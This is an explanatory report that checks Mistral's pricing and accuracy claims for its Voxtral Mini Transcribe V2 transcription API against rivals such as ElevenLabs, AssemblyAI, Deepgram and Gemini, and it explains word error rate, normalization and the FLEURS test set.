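# Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2: its price, accuracy and speed compared with rival transcription services

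## What Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 is and what Mistral claimed for it

Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 (V2 for short) is a speech-to-text service from Mistral AI, an artificial intelligence company in Paris. A customer sends a recording and gets back the words as text, with labels for who spoke and when. Mistral released V2 on 4 February 2026 at $0.003 per minute of audio, and said that it made fewer errors than several better-known services and cost a fifth as much as one of the strongest. Mistral has since moved on to a newer generation. In Mistral's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2* (2026), the model's page in the company's documentation, V2 carries the label "deprecated", a deprecation date of 31 October 2026 and a notice that sends developers to Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 instead. (Mistral's documentation writes the name with a plain "2". It is the same model.)

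### Transcription APIs and their buyers

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. With a transcription API, a developer's program uploads an audio file, and the provider's servers run a speech model on it and return the transcript as text. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison published a complete request to V2 on the day of its release, in *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (Willison, 2026). Its seven short lines contain the address of Mistral's server, a secret key that identifies the paying account, the name of the model, the audio file (a library talk about pelicans) and three settings. Two settings turn on speaker labels and timestamps, and the third provides the correct spelling of "Datasette", a piece of Willison's own software.

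The buyers are mostly organizations with more recorded speech than anyone has time to transcribe. VentureBeat's *Mistral drops Voxtral Transcribe 2* mentions medical consultations, financial advice calls and legal depositions. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science operations, also told the outlet about technicians who walk through a loud factory, shout out what they see on the machines in a vocabulary "that no one is able to spell except these people", and want notes with timestamps and speaker labels. These buyers can also choose OpenAI's Whisper, which is available as both a paid service and a free download, or buy transcription from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, or companies built around it, such as AssemblyAI and Deepgram.

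These companies sell two kinds of transcription. Batch transcription works on a finished recording. Streaming transcription produces text while the speaker is still talking, which live subtitles and voice assistants need. The choice affects accuracy as well as timing. Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Voxtral Realtime* that a batch model can use the sound both before and after a word, while a streaming model must produce the word before the later sound has arrived. The next word often shows whether a speaker said "their" or "there", but a streaming model can use it only if the user accepts a delay.

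Buyers compare services on price and a few standard measures. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript, so 4% means about four mistakes per hundred words. Diarization means labelling which speaker said what. Speed factor is the length of the audio divided by the time the service takes to return the transcript, so an hour of audio returned in one minute gives a speed factor of 60.

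### What V2 does

V2 is a batch service. Mistral's *Speech Transcription* lists 13 languages for it: English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic, French, Portuguese, Russian, German, Japanese, Korean, Italian and Dutch. A single request can hold up to three hours of audio, and three hours costs 54 cents at the launch price. The first Voxtral, from July 2025, could handle only 30 to 40 minutes, according to *Mistral AI Launches Voxtral Transcribe 2 With Sub-200ms Latency* (Bishop, 2026).

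The first Voxtral also had no speaker labels, and Mistral was still looking for partners to help design them. In V2, developers can turn them on with one setting. Another setting adds start and end times for each segment of speech or each word. Word times are useful for subtitles and for finding when somebody used a certain phrase in a long recording.

Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 also accepts a custom vocabulary, a feature Mistral calls context biasing. The developer sends a list of up to 100 words or phrases with the audio, and the model favours them where the sound is ambiguous. The sample in Mistral's developer guide, *Offline Transcription*, is a farewell speech by Barack Obama, and its list includes "Joplin" and "Charleston", place names that a model could easily misspell. Adapting a speech model to a trade's jargon used to mean training it further on examples, but this feature needs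 only a text list.

According to the guide, Mistral optimized context biasing for English and describes its support for other languages as experimental, so a list of drug names will probably help less with French recordings than with English ones. The service detects the language automatically, but developers can improve accuracy by specifying it. They can't do this in a request that also asks for timestamps, which subtitles need.

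V2 has closed weights, meaning that Mistral has not released the numbers the model learned in training, so nobody else can run it. The Decoder's *Voxtral Transcribe 2 offers speech recognition at $0.003 per minute* says the model is available only through the API, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat, and a playground, a web page where people can try the service without writing code. The playground, which Willison called excellent, takes up to ten files of up to 1 GB each, according to a personal blog post, The Daily Pac's *Mistral AI launches Voxtral Transcribe* (2026).

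Mistral says in its documentation that all its transcription models support "secure on-premise or private cloud setups", which would let a customer meet European data protection law or American health privacy law without sending audio to Mistral's servers. Because V2 can't be downloaded, such a setup must require a separate arrangement with Mistral.

### Voxtral Realtime, the other model of the same day

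Mistral released two models on 4 February, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 and Voxtral Realtime. Their joint name, Voxtral Transcribe 2, is easy to confuse with the name of the first. Realtime is a streaming model and costs $0.006 per minute through Mistral's API, twice the price of V2. Its weights are open under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, so anyone may download them, change them and use them commercially without paying Mistral. The download is 8.87 GB, as Willison noted. With about four billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), Realtime is small enough to run on a good laptop.

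Realtime's users choose how long the model waits before it writes, and a longer wait makes it more accurate. Bishop reported that Realtime matches V2 at a delay of 2.4 seconds and adds 1–2% to the word error rate at 480 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues measured somewhat larger gaps on FLEURS, a public test set of sentences that people read aloud in many languages. Averaged over the 13 languages, Realtime trailed V2 by 0.8 percentage points at 2.4 seconds and 2.8 points at 480 milliseconds. The English results were closer to Bishop's figures. At 480 milliseconds, Realtime trailed V2 by 1.2 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones, and at 2.4 seconds it was slightly ahead on the long ones. So apart from price, a buyer who does not need live text has a reason to prefer V2 mainly when the audio is in languages other than English.

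Much of the launch coverage confused V2 with Realtime. VentureBeat opened its report by saying that both models could run entirely on a smartphone or laptop, which is true only of Realtime. Stock's explanation in the same article, that the model has just four billion parameters and fits almost anywhere, also matches Realtime. The summary above Bishop's article advertises "real-time streaming at $0.003/min" with open weights, which combines V2's price with Realtime's streaming and open weights. A company relying on that summary would have budgeted half the actual cost of live captions, or expected to run V2 on its own machines.

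### Whether V2 still works

Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, a deprecated model stays accessible until its retirement date, after which requests fail with a 404 ("not found") error. Mistral gives no retirement date for V2 on the model's page or in its *Changelog*, where the company announced the third generation on 20 October 2026.

V2 will probably stop working at the end of April 2027, six months after 31 October 2026. The policy sets six months' notice for models in General Availability, Mistral's term for finished releases that it considers fit for production. V2 seems to have been one, because only such models may have an alias ending in "-latest", and in the developers' guide the alias voxtral-mini-latest ran V2. V2 should therefore still be working in early December 2026. *Voice*, the overview page of Mistral's current audio documentation, is consistent with this. It covers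 the new models and refers developers whose code "still calls Voxtral 2 models" to a migration guide.

The April date may not be reliable, since Mistral's changelog shows that on 29 September 2026 it deprecated OCR 4.0, a model for reading documents, and scheduled its retirement for the next day. The alias is also a risk, because Mistral may point it at a newer model with different behaviour and a different price. Developers who want only V2 have to request it by its fixed name, voxtral-mini-2602.

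Those who do move to the replacement will pay about the same. Mistral's October announcement, *Voxtral 3*, gives the price as $0.0035 a minute, and its technical post of 1 December, *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, gives it as $0.003.

### Mistral's case for V2

At launch Mistral argued that V2 was the best value on the market. Bishop's report has the fullest version of the claims behind this, and they can be laid out as premises and a conclusion:

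1. V2 costs $0.003 per minute of audio.
2. This is about a fifth of the price of Scribe v2, the transcription model of the voice company ElevenLabs.
3. V2 has a word error rate of about 4% on FLEURS, lower than GPT-4o mini Transcribe (from OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash (from Google), AssemblyAI Universal and Deepgram Nova.
4. V2 is about as accurate as Scribe v2.
5. V2 processes audio about three times as fast as Scribe v2.

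Conclusion: V2 offers "the best price-performance of any transcription API", a phrase of Mistral's that The Daily Pac quotes.

Anyone can check Mistral's price, and how it compares with Scribe v2's, against the two published price lists. The 4% figure, the lead over the four rivals, the equal accuracy with Scribe v2 and the threefold speed all come from Mistral's own measurements. VentureBeat said at the time that independent verification would take a while. A seller's measurements are still useful, especially on a public test set like FLEURS, where others can repeat the work. But the seller chooses which test to run, which languages to average and which rivals to put on the chart, and each choice can change a result by more than the difference between two good services.

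At an ordinary talking pace of 150 words a minute, an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, so a 4% error rate means 360 errors. Many would be trivial, but Stock told VentureBeat that a transcription model "basically cannot make any mistake", because users who lose trust in a product stop using it. By that standard, even the error rate Mistral advertised leaves a lot of room for a better competitor.

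If all five premises are true, the conclusion more or less follows for Scribe v2, because a buyer who cares only about accuracy, speed and price has no reason to choose the slower, more expensive of two equally accurate services. It doesn't necessarily follow for the other four rivals, because the premises don't include their prices. If Deepgram, for example, charged less than $0.003, a buyer would have to decide how much avoiding an error is worth, and the answer would be different for a court reporter and for a company that only wants its old calls to be searchable.

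Mistral did make a broader claim that would close this gap. VentureBeat reported that the company claimed to beat OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Deepgram on accuracy while undercutting all of them on price, and that V2 cost roughly a fifth as much as "major competitors" in general. It also reported that Mistral claimed the lowest word error rate of any transcription service, whereas in Bishop's account V2 only matches Scribe v2. These broader claims are much easier to refute. A single cheaper service from one of those companies would refute the claim about price, and a single more accurate service would refute the claim about errors. The five premises state Mistral's position more carefully and are fairer to test.

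The premises also leave out how often the speaker labels are right, although Mistral presented diarization as one of the main new features of V2. Label accuracy hardly matters when one person is dictating a letter, but it matters a great deal for a board meeting or a medical consultation, because a transcript can have every word correct and still attribute a patient's words to the doctor.

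## Price per minute: what is billed and what rivals charge

V2's price of $0.003 per minute comes to $0.18 an hour, as Willison noted on the day of release. At that rate, a company would pay $180 to transcribe 1,000 hours of recorded phone calls. The bill is easy to predict because it depends only on the length of the recordings, not on how much speech they contain or how long Mistral's servers take to process them.

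Some rivals charge in different ways, and some set a low price for plain text but add a fee for speaker labels. To compare them fairly, a buyer has to convert all the prices to one unit and check what each one includes.

### How providers charge for transcription

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI services, explains in *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* how it converts four kinds of bill into an estimated cost per 1,000 minutes of audio.

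Many providers, like Mistral, charge by the duration of the audio. AssemblyAI, for example, charges $0.15 an hour for its Universal-2 model, which is $2.50 per 1,000 minutes.

Other providers charge for the time their computers spend processing the audio. At $1 per hour of computer time, for example, a model with a speed factor of 20 processes 1,000 minutes of audio in 50 minutes, so the customer pays about 83 cents. At a speed factor of 10, the same audio costs $1.67. Artificial Analysis times each of these services on a varied sample of audio and calculates the cost from that.

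Google's Gemini models take audio as well as text, and customers pay for them by the token, a small chunk of text or sound. They pay for the tokens in the recording, those in the transcript, and the "reasoning" tokens that some models produce to work through a task before answering. Token prices don't directly show the price per minute, so Artificial Analysis transcribes a representative sample and checks how many tokens the provider bills.

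The last billing method is the subscription. ElevenLabs' *Speech to Text*, a documentation page from October 2025, listed a Creator plan at $22 a month that included almost 63 hours of transcription. The effective price was $0.35 an hour for a customer who used all the hours and $2.20 an hour for one who used ten. Artificial Analysis prices subscription services using the plan with the lowest upfront price that can realistically handle 1,000 minutes a month.

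### The unstable price of Gemini 2.5 Flash

Of the rivals that Mistral named, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the price that is hardest to pin down. Artificial Analysis' *语音转文本 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the company's transcription leaderboard, had it at $6.66 per 1,000 minutes on 27 October 2026. Three weeks later, on 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *音声文字起こしAIモデル・プロバイダーランキング*, the Japanese edition, had it at $2.51. Most of the other Gemini models moved as well:

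| Model | 27 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $6.66 | $2.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | $6.56 | $0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (High) | $13.70 | $4.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | $5.83 | $1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $11.39 | $8.69 |

At $3.00, V2 cost less than half as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash according to the October figures, but a fifth more according to the November ones. For 1,000 hours of audio, the two estimates for Gemini are about $400 and $151.

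Google probably didn't cut its prices, or at least a cut can't fully explain the difference between the October and November estimates. AssemblyAI resells Google's models, and in late October it charged $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.40 for Flash Lite. Its input price for Flash was three times its price for Flash Lite. With gaps that large, transcription with the two models should cost very different amounts, as it does in the November figures, but the October estimates were only ten cents apart. It seems more likely that the October estimates were wrong and Artificial Analysis corrected them. The Chinese edition also gave an older version number for the company's accuracy index, so its price estimates may already have been out of date when it was published.

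Some prices that aren't based on tokens also changed between the same two dates. The figure for Reson8's Resonant-1 rose from $3.60 to $22.33, and the figure for Gladia's Solaria-3 fell from $10.16 to $2.98. But the prices of V2 and the other four rivals that Mistral named at launch were the same on both dates, so Gemini is the only one of them whose price needs this much caution. A buyer considering Gemini would do better to transcribe a few hours of their own audio and check the bill.

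### What the rivals named at launch charge

The list prices below are for transcription alone and come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* as of 24 November 2026.

| Service | Per 1,000 minutes | Per 1,000 hours | Compared with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal | $2.50 | $150 | 17% less |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $2.51 | $151 | 16% less |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $3.00 | $180 | |
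| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | $3.00 | $180 | the same |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | $3.67 | $220 | 22% more |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | $4.30 | $258 | 43% more |

V2's price is in the middle of this group. That is hard to reconcile with the highlights of the launch announcement, where Mistral promised "the lowest word error rate, at the lowest price point". AssemblyAI charges less. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-4o mini Transcribe, so a buyer choosing between that and V2 can decide on accuracy and features.

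These prices are from November, but Mistral made its claim in February. V2 might have been cheaper than Universal then, if AssemblyAI cut Universal's price between those dates. Even so, the claim would hold only if it excluded the companies that host OpenAI's free Whisper model, some of which charge well under half of V2's price.

The choice of rivals also affects how cheap V2 looks. AssemblyAI sells newer models than Universal-2 at $3.50 per 1,000 minutes, a little more than V2. Amazon Transcribe and OpenAI's larger GPT-4o Transcribe both cost $6.00, twice V2's price, so customers of either could have saved half by switching, a larger saving than any in the table. Mistral's announcement compared V2 with OpenAI's smaller, cheaper model.

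Artificial Analysis lists Scribe v2 at $3.67 per 1,000 minutes, which is probably slightly too high. It lists the successor, Scribe v3, at $3.33, but in November ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed both models at $0.20 an hour, or $3.33 per 1,000 minutes. The $3.67 figure corresponds to $0.22 an hour, which ElevenLabs used to charge its largest self-service customers, so it may be out of date. At the current list price, 1,000 hours with Scribe v2 cost $200, $20 more than with Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2.

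### The one-fifth claim

Mistral advertised a much larger difference than $20 in $200. It said V2 matched Scribe v2 on quality "at one-fifth the cost". If V2's $0.003 a minute is a fifth of Scribe v2's price, then Scribe v2 cost $0.015 a minute, which is $0.90 an hour, or $900 for 1,000 hours.

Mistral doesn't specify in the text of its announcement which ElevenLabs price it used. It may have been the price of a particular subscription plan, an extra charge, or a price that ElevenLabs has since cut.

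ElevenLabs released Scribe v2 in January 2026, but its announcement, *Introducing Scribe v2*, doesn't include a price. The best guide to February's prices is the October 2025 table for the previous model, Scribe v1, in ElevenLabs' documentation. The last column gives Voxtral V2's $0.18 an hour as a share of the highest rate on each plan.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Hours included | Per included hour | Per extra hour | V2's price as a share |
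|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $5 | 12.5 | $0.40 | not available | 45% |
| Creator | $22 | 62.9 | $0.35 | $0.48 | 38% |
| Pro | $99 | 300 | $0.33 | $0.40 | 45% |
| Scale | $330 | 1,100 | $0.30 | $0.33 | 55% |
| Business | $1,320 | 6,000 | $0.22 | $0.22 | 82% |

No plan cost close to $0.90 an hour. The highest rate was $0.48, for Creator customers who had used up their included hours, and V2 cost three-eighths of that. The company with 1,000 hours of calls would have paid $330 for the month on the Scale plan, so V2 would have saved it $150.

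ElevenLabs could have priced Scribe v2 differently from v1, but there is weak evidence that it hadn't yet overhauled its plans. *ElevenLabs Pricing in 2026*, a price tracker, still listed monthly fees of $5 for Starter, $99 for Pro and $330 for Scale as of 26 February 2026. Trackers like this sometimes repeat old prices.

In November 2026 ElevenLabs added charges of $0.05 an hour for keyterm prompting (its name for a custom vocabulary) and $0.07 an hour for transcript editing. With both, a customer on the old $0.48 rate would have paid $0.60 an hour. LiveKit, which resells other firms' speech models, charges $0.0105 a minute, or $0.63 an hour, for the streaming version of Scribe v2. Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 costs 29% of that, though streaming is a different product.

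ElevenLabs lowered its prices during 2026. The payments company Stripe announced that ElevenLabs had adopted Stripe's usage-based billing for new pay-as-you-go plans, and by June LLM Reference's *Scribe v2* listed the model at $0.20 an hour. So Voxtral V2's price advantage over ElevenLabs was almost certainly bigger in February than it is now.

But a price cut would have to be very large to make the claim true. According to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Scribe model can transcribe the world's fastest speaker*, the first Scribe launched at $0.40 an hour, with half off for the first six weeks. In June 2025 ElevenLabs still gave $0.40 as its starting price. It would have had to more than double that for Scribe v2 in January 2026 and then cut it by 78% before the summer, while everyone else was getting cheaper. None of the prices from before or after February is evidence that this happened.

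The October prices work out to $0.90 an hour only for subscribers who leave most of their plan unused. A Creator customer who transcribed 24 of the plan's almost 63 hours in a month paid about that much per hour, as did a Starter customer who transcribed five and a half hours. These light users would have paid about a fifth as much with V2. But any subscription looks expensive per hour when most of it goes unused, and Mistral didn't limit its claim to light users.

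Another possibility is that the one-fifth figure came from a comparison with a different rival. VentureBeat reported the claim as a fifth of the price of "major competitors". Google charges $16.00 per 1,000 minutes for Chirp 3, its dedicated transcription model, and V2 costs 19% of that, so the claim would have been true of Chirp 3. But Mistral named Scribe v2, which in February probably cost between 1.2 and 2.7 times as much as V2, depending on the plan, so the claim of a fivefold difference looks wrong.

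### What the price of a minute includes

Mistral lists only one price for V2, so transcribing 1,000 hours of audio costs $180 even with speaker labels, word-level timestamps and a custom vocabulary turned on. Most rivals charge extra for at least one of these features.

- ElevenLabs includes speaker labels and word timestamps in the price of Scribe v2, and charges $0.05 an hour for a custom vocabulary.
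- AssemblyAI adds $0.02 an hour for speaker labels and $0.05 for a custom vocabulary of up to 200 terms.
- Deepgram adds $0.0020 a minute for speaker labels and $0.0013 for a custom vocabulary, according to Deepgram's *Pricing*. In hourly terms that is $0.12 and $0.078.

Deepgram charges six times as much as AssemblyAI for speaker labels, which is easy to miss because one company quotes its fees by the minute and the other by the hour. AssemblyAI's *Pricing built for innovation* makes keyterms prompting seem included in the transcription service by mentioning it alongside word-level timestamps, but the company's detailed price reference lists it as an extra $0.05.

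AssemblyAI calls this approach "unbundled" pricing and argues that it is cheaper for customers who need only transcription and one or two extras. Of these customers, only those whose single extra is speaker labels would pay less than with V2. Universal-2 costs $0.17 an hour with speaker labels, $0.20 with a custom vocabulary and $0.22 with both, compared with $0.18 for V2.

How a provider rounds billed time matters to customers with many short recordings, such as voice messages. Deepgram and AssemblyAI both bill by the second, and AssemblyAI has no minimum charge. A provider that rounded each file up to a full minute would bill a 14-second message at more than four times its actual length. Mistral gave no rounding rule when it announced V2's price, so a customer with a million voice messages should send a few hundred first and check the bill.

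Free credit can change the ranking for a one-off job. Deepgram gives new customers $200, which never expires, and AssemblyAI gives them $50. At list prices, a new customer with 1,000 hours of old recordings and no need for speaker labels would pay Deepgram $58 and AssemblyAI $100, against $180 for V2. Deepgram, the most expensive service in the table above, would therefore be the cheapest for this customer. ElevenLabs' free allowance is only four and a half hours a month, worth 90 cents. Free credit makes little difference to a call centre that records 1,000 hours every week, which would use it up within days.

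Regular customers care more about volume discounts, which are modest. Deepgram takes up to 20% off for customers who prepay at least $4,000 a year. At the full discount, Nova-3 would cost $3.44 per 1,000 minutes, still more than V2. Customers who exceed their prepaid credit pay the discounted rate plus 10%. ElevenLabs no longer offers a lower rate on bigger plans. Its $990 Business plan includes 4,950 hours, or $0.20 an hour, the same rate as the $6 Starter plan. Both companies negotiate individually with large customers and don't publish those prices.

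### The comparison for a buyer who needs speaker labels

The table below gives the cost of transcribing 1,000 hours of audio with and without speaker labels, at pay-as-you-go list prices from October to December 2026, excluding free credit. The Nova-3 price adds Deepgram's add-on fees to Artificial Analysis' figure for plain transcription. Deepgram's published rates for plain transcription are for streaming, and the company says only that pre-recorded audio "runs lower".

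| Service | Transcript only | With speaker labels | With labels and custom vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-2 | $150 | $170 | $220 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | $200 | $200 | $250 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | $258 | $378 | $456 |

GPT-4o mini Transcribe and Gemini 2.5 Flash are missing because neither has a list price for speaker labels.

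V2 compares much better on price with labels than it does for plain transcription, costing less than half as much as Nova-3. Universal-2 is still cheaper, but only by $10 per 1,000 hours, which is too little to affect the choice. For a buyer who also needs a custom vocabulary, Mistral is the cheapest of the four. Mistral's price advantage is therefore mostly over Deepgram and on the extras, which the claim about ElevenLabs rather obscured.

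V2 accepts up to 100 vocabulary terms per request, so a hospital couldn't fit a list of 800 drug names into one. Universal-2 accepts 200. ElevenLabs gave a limit of 100 for Scribe v2 at launch, but LLM Reference now lists it as 1,000.

AssemblyAI also sells experimental speaker labelling for recordings with many speakers or difficult sound. It costs $0.065 an hour, compared with $0.02 for standard labelling, and raises the price of 1,000 hours with Universal-2 to $215. For recordings that need it, V2 is $35 cheaper, assuming its ordinary speaker labelling can handle the same audio.

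Many call centres record the agent and the customer on separate channels of a stereo file, which shows who is speaking without paid speaker labels. But Deepgram and AssemblyAI bill each channel separately, so a thousand hours of stereo calls are billed as 2,000 hours, which cost $300 with AssemblyAI's Universal-2 and $516 with Deepgram's Nova-3. Merging the channels into one and paying for speaker labels is cheaper, at $170 and $378. AssemblyAI suggests merging when a separate transcript of each channel isn't needed. The call centre then loses its perfect record of who was speaking and relies on labels the model assigns, which can be wrong.

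## Word error rate and the 4% figure on the FLEURS test

V2 is cheap at $180 for 1,000 hours of recordings, but a customer who has to pay someone to correct the transcripts may not save anything. Mistral's main evidence that the transcripts need little correcting was a word error rate of about 4% on FLEURS. Mistral's paper *Voxtral Realtime* gives V2's score in each language, and the average over all 13 languages is 5.90%. Without Arabic, Korean and Hindi, where V2 makes the most errors, the average is 4.05%, which is probably the source of the 4% figure.

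### Counting the errors in one sentence

To measure word error rate (WER), a tester compares the transcript with a reference, which is a transcript that people have checked against the recording. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, give the usual formula:

WER = (S + I + D) ÷ N × 100%

S, I and D are the numbers of substitutions (wrong words), insertions (extra words) and deletions (missing words), and N is the number of words in the reference transcript.

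Suppose a doctor says "give the patient five milligrams of morphine tonight" and gets back "give patient five milligrams of more feen tonight". Each version has eight words. A program that compared the first word with the first, the second with the second and so on would find six errors, because the missing "the" pushes the words after it out of place. So the scoring program lines up the two versions in whatever way needs the fewest corrections:

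| Reference | give | the | patient | five | milligrams | of | morphine | | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | give | | patient | five | milligrams | of | more | feen | tonight |
| Error | | deletion | | | | | substitution | insertion | |

That makes three errors against eight reference words, a WER of 37.5%.

WER gives every word the same weight. If the only mistake had been the missing "the", the score would have been 12.5%, the same as if the only mistake had been writing "methadone" instead of "morphine". The second mistake would matter far more to a hospital. Mistral reported in December 2026 that its newer speech models did better on medication names when it built them on a larger language model. But drug names are such a small share of most speech that even a big improvement on them would hardly change the overall WER.

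WER can also exceed 100%, because a service can add any number of extra words. If somebody says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes I think so", three words have been added to a one-word reference, so the WER is 300%. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) reports a WER of 287.4% for a small version of Whisper in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and attributes this to the number of inserted words.

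A bigger model can fail like this too. *AHELM* (2025), an evaluation of models that accept audio, reports word error rates for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash of 269.6% on German audiobooks and 112.4% on Spanish ones, but 6.9% on French. Wrong and missing words together can't outnumber the words in the reference, so at least 170 of every 270 German errors must have been extra words. The model probably got stuck repeating itself on some recordings. Its average error rate over seven languages was 60.3%, although it was under 13% in five of them. Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues (2025) at Mistral tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on German recordings from the same collection for *Voxtral*, the technical report on the first Voxtral models, and got an error rate of only 6.52%.

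### Normalization

Before counting errors, testers normalize both transcripts, rewriting them in a common form so that "25" and "twenty-five" match. Many use the code that OpenAI published with Whisper. For English, this code converts text to lowercase, removes punctuation, expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and turns spelled-out numbers into digits. For other languages, it does little more than convert text to lowercase and remove punctuation.

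Even the English version makes mistakes. Kacprzak and Fraś tried it on "It's twelve twenty-five" and "It's 12:25", which should match. The code turned the first into "it is 1225" and the second into "it is 12 25", so a perfect transcript was scored as having two errors in three words. In their worst example, a spoken list of numbers, the code merged the whole reference into "3002" and gave another perfect transcript a WER of 500%.

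Even in ordinary recordings, the way numbers are written can affect error rates enough to reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on English speeches from the European Parliament, with and without a prompt that made it spell out numbers. The reference transcripts also spelled out numbers, so without number normalization the prompted version had the lower error rate, at 8.38% against 8.46%. Normalizing the numbers on both sides showed that the prompt had made Whisper slightly less accurate, with an error rate of 8.36% against 7.87%. On speeches from the Polish parliament, two correct transcripts that differed only in how they wrote numbers disagreed by about 2.2%, which is more than the gap between many rival services.

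Whisper's normalization code makes Hindi error rates misleadingly low. Hindi writes most of its vowels as signs attached to consonants, and the code wrongly treats the signs as punctuation and replaces them with spaces. This splits words into fragments, which raises the word count of the reference and lowers the error rate. Manohar and colleagues scored the same Hindi transcripts from FLEURS with and without normalization, and found that it lowered the WER from 86.9% to 65.0%. In English the reduction was 5.1 points.

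The choice of alphabet also affects the error rate. According to *SN-WER* (2026), Whisper had a word error rate of 113% on FLEURS in Odia, a language of eastern India, partly because it wrote some words in Roman letters. Ignoring the difference in script lowered the rate to 102%, which is still very high.

*Voxtral Realtime* doesn't specify how Mistral normalized V2's transcripts. If Mistral used Whisper's code, the Hindi scores of V2 and the other models in the table look better than they should. Comparisons within one language are therefore safer than the absolute figures.

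### Character error rate

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program can't count the words without first guessing where each one starts. Testers instead use character error rate (CER), which has the same formula but counts S, I, D and N in characters. *FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the test set, uses CER for all 102 of its languages. Mistral uses it only for Chinese and Japanese.

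CER is usually lower than WER for the same transcript. If the doctor's sentence came back with "morphene" for "morphine" and no other mistake, one word in eight would be wrong but only one letter in 45, so the WER would be 12.5% and the CER about 2%. Mistral's averages combine WER for most languages with CER for two, so V2's scores of 4.14% in Japanese (CER) and 4.32% in French (WER) don't mean it is about equally good at both.

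Korean has spaces, but Conneau and colleagues warn that transcribers use them irregularly. Mistral scores Korean in words, so splitting a phrase differently from the reference counts as an error even if every character is right. This may explain some of V2's 12.29% error rate in Korean.

### What FLEURS contains

Conneau and colleagues at Google and Meta built FLEURS from an existing set of sentences for testing machine translation. The sentences come from English Wikipedia, on subjects such as science, politics, travel and sport, and human translators had already translated them into 101 other languages. The researchers took 2,009 of them and had three native speakers of each language read every sentence aloud. Other workers then checked the recordings and discarded any that didn't match the text.

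This produced about 12 hours of speech per language, most of it for training models. The test set is just under three hours per language and uses 350 sentences. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) reports an average of 2.3 recordings per sentence after the checks, so there are about 800 clips per language, none longer than 30 seconds.

The test portion has only roughly 18,000 words for a western European language, so a tenth of a percentage point is 18 words. Errors also cluster, because several speakers read the same sentences, and a model that misspells a village's name in one recording will probably misspell it in the next. Gaps of a tenth or two between services could easily be due to chance.

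Conneau and colleagues kept recordings made in noisy places, but the recordings are easy to transcribe in other ways. One person reads a finished sentence, so there are none of the hesitations, mid-sentence changes of mind and overlapping speech that are common in meetings and phone calls. When two people speak at once, V2 typically transcribes only one of them, according to Mistral. Every word from the other speaker then counts as a deletion.

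FLEURS has also been public since 2022, so developers may have trained a model on the test recordings, on purpose or by accident. Artificial Analysis keeps half of the audio in its English index unpublished for this reason.

### V2's scores and the average of ten languages

*Voxtral Realtime* reports these FLEURS error rates for V2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe. The Japanese and Chinese scores are character error rates.

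| Language | V2 | GPT-4o mini Transcribe | V2's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.17% | 2.82% | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 2.63% | 3.41% | 0.78 |
| English | 3.32% | 3.65% | 0.33 |
| German | 3.54% | 4.07% | 0.53 |
| Portuguese | 3.56% | 5.04% | 1.48 |
| Japanese | 4.14% | 9.89% | 5.75 |
| French | 4.32% | 5.84% | 1.52 |
| Russian | 4.75% | 5.30% | 0.55 |
| Dutch | 4.78% | 6.00% | 1.22 |
| Chinese | 7.30% | 15.43% | 8.13 |
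| Hindi | 10.33% | 8.39% | −1.94 |
| Korean | 12.29% | 19.46% | 7.17 |
| Arabic | 13.54% | 13.99% | 0.45 |

V2's word error rate averages 5.90% across the 13 languages. The average is 12.05% for Arabic, Korean and Hindi, and 4.05% for the other ten.

Mistral's announcement gave the figure as "approximately 4%", averaged over the "top-10 languages" in FLEURS, according to the caption of its chart. The text doesn't name the ten, so it is an inference that they are the languages V2 transcribes most accurately. If "top" instead meant the most widely spoken of V2's languages, the average would be 5.74%, which is too high to round to 4%. That group, based on the speaker counts in Conneau and colleagues' paper, includes Hindi and Arabic and leaves out Italian, Korean and Dutch.

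Only two of the 286 possible sets of ten languages from the 13 have an average below 4.5%. One contains the ten languages with the lowest error rates, and the other replaces Chinese with Hindi and averages 4.35%. Unless Mistral used different measurements for the announcement, it must have left out Arabic and Korean, and almost certainly Hindi too.

In either case, the average is a poor guide for a customer whose recordings are all in one language, because error rates differ widely between languages. At 9,000 words an hour, transcripts of Italian recordings would contain about 195 errors an hour, and transcripts of Arabic recordings about 1,220.

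The choice of languages can also change which rival looks better. Over all 13, GPT-4o mini Transcribe has a lower error rate than Whisper, at 7.95% against 8.23%. Over V2's ten best, Whisper has the lower rate, at 4.83% against 6.15%, because the ten exclude Hindi, where Whisper gets 28.87%. V2's lead over Whisper also shrinks, from 2.3 points to 0.8. Whisper is free to download, so a company with only European recordings might reasonably decide that 0.8 points isn't worth paying for.

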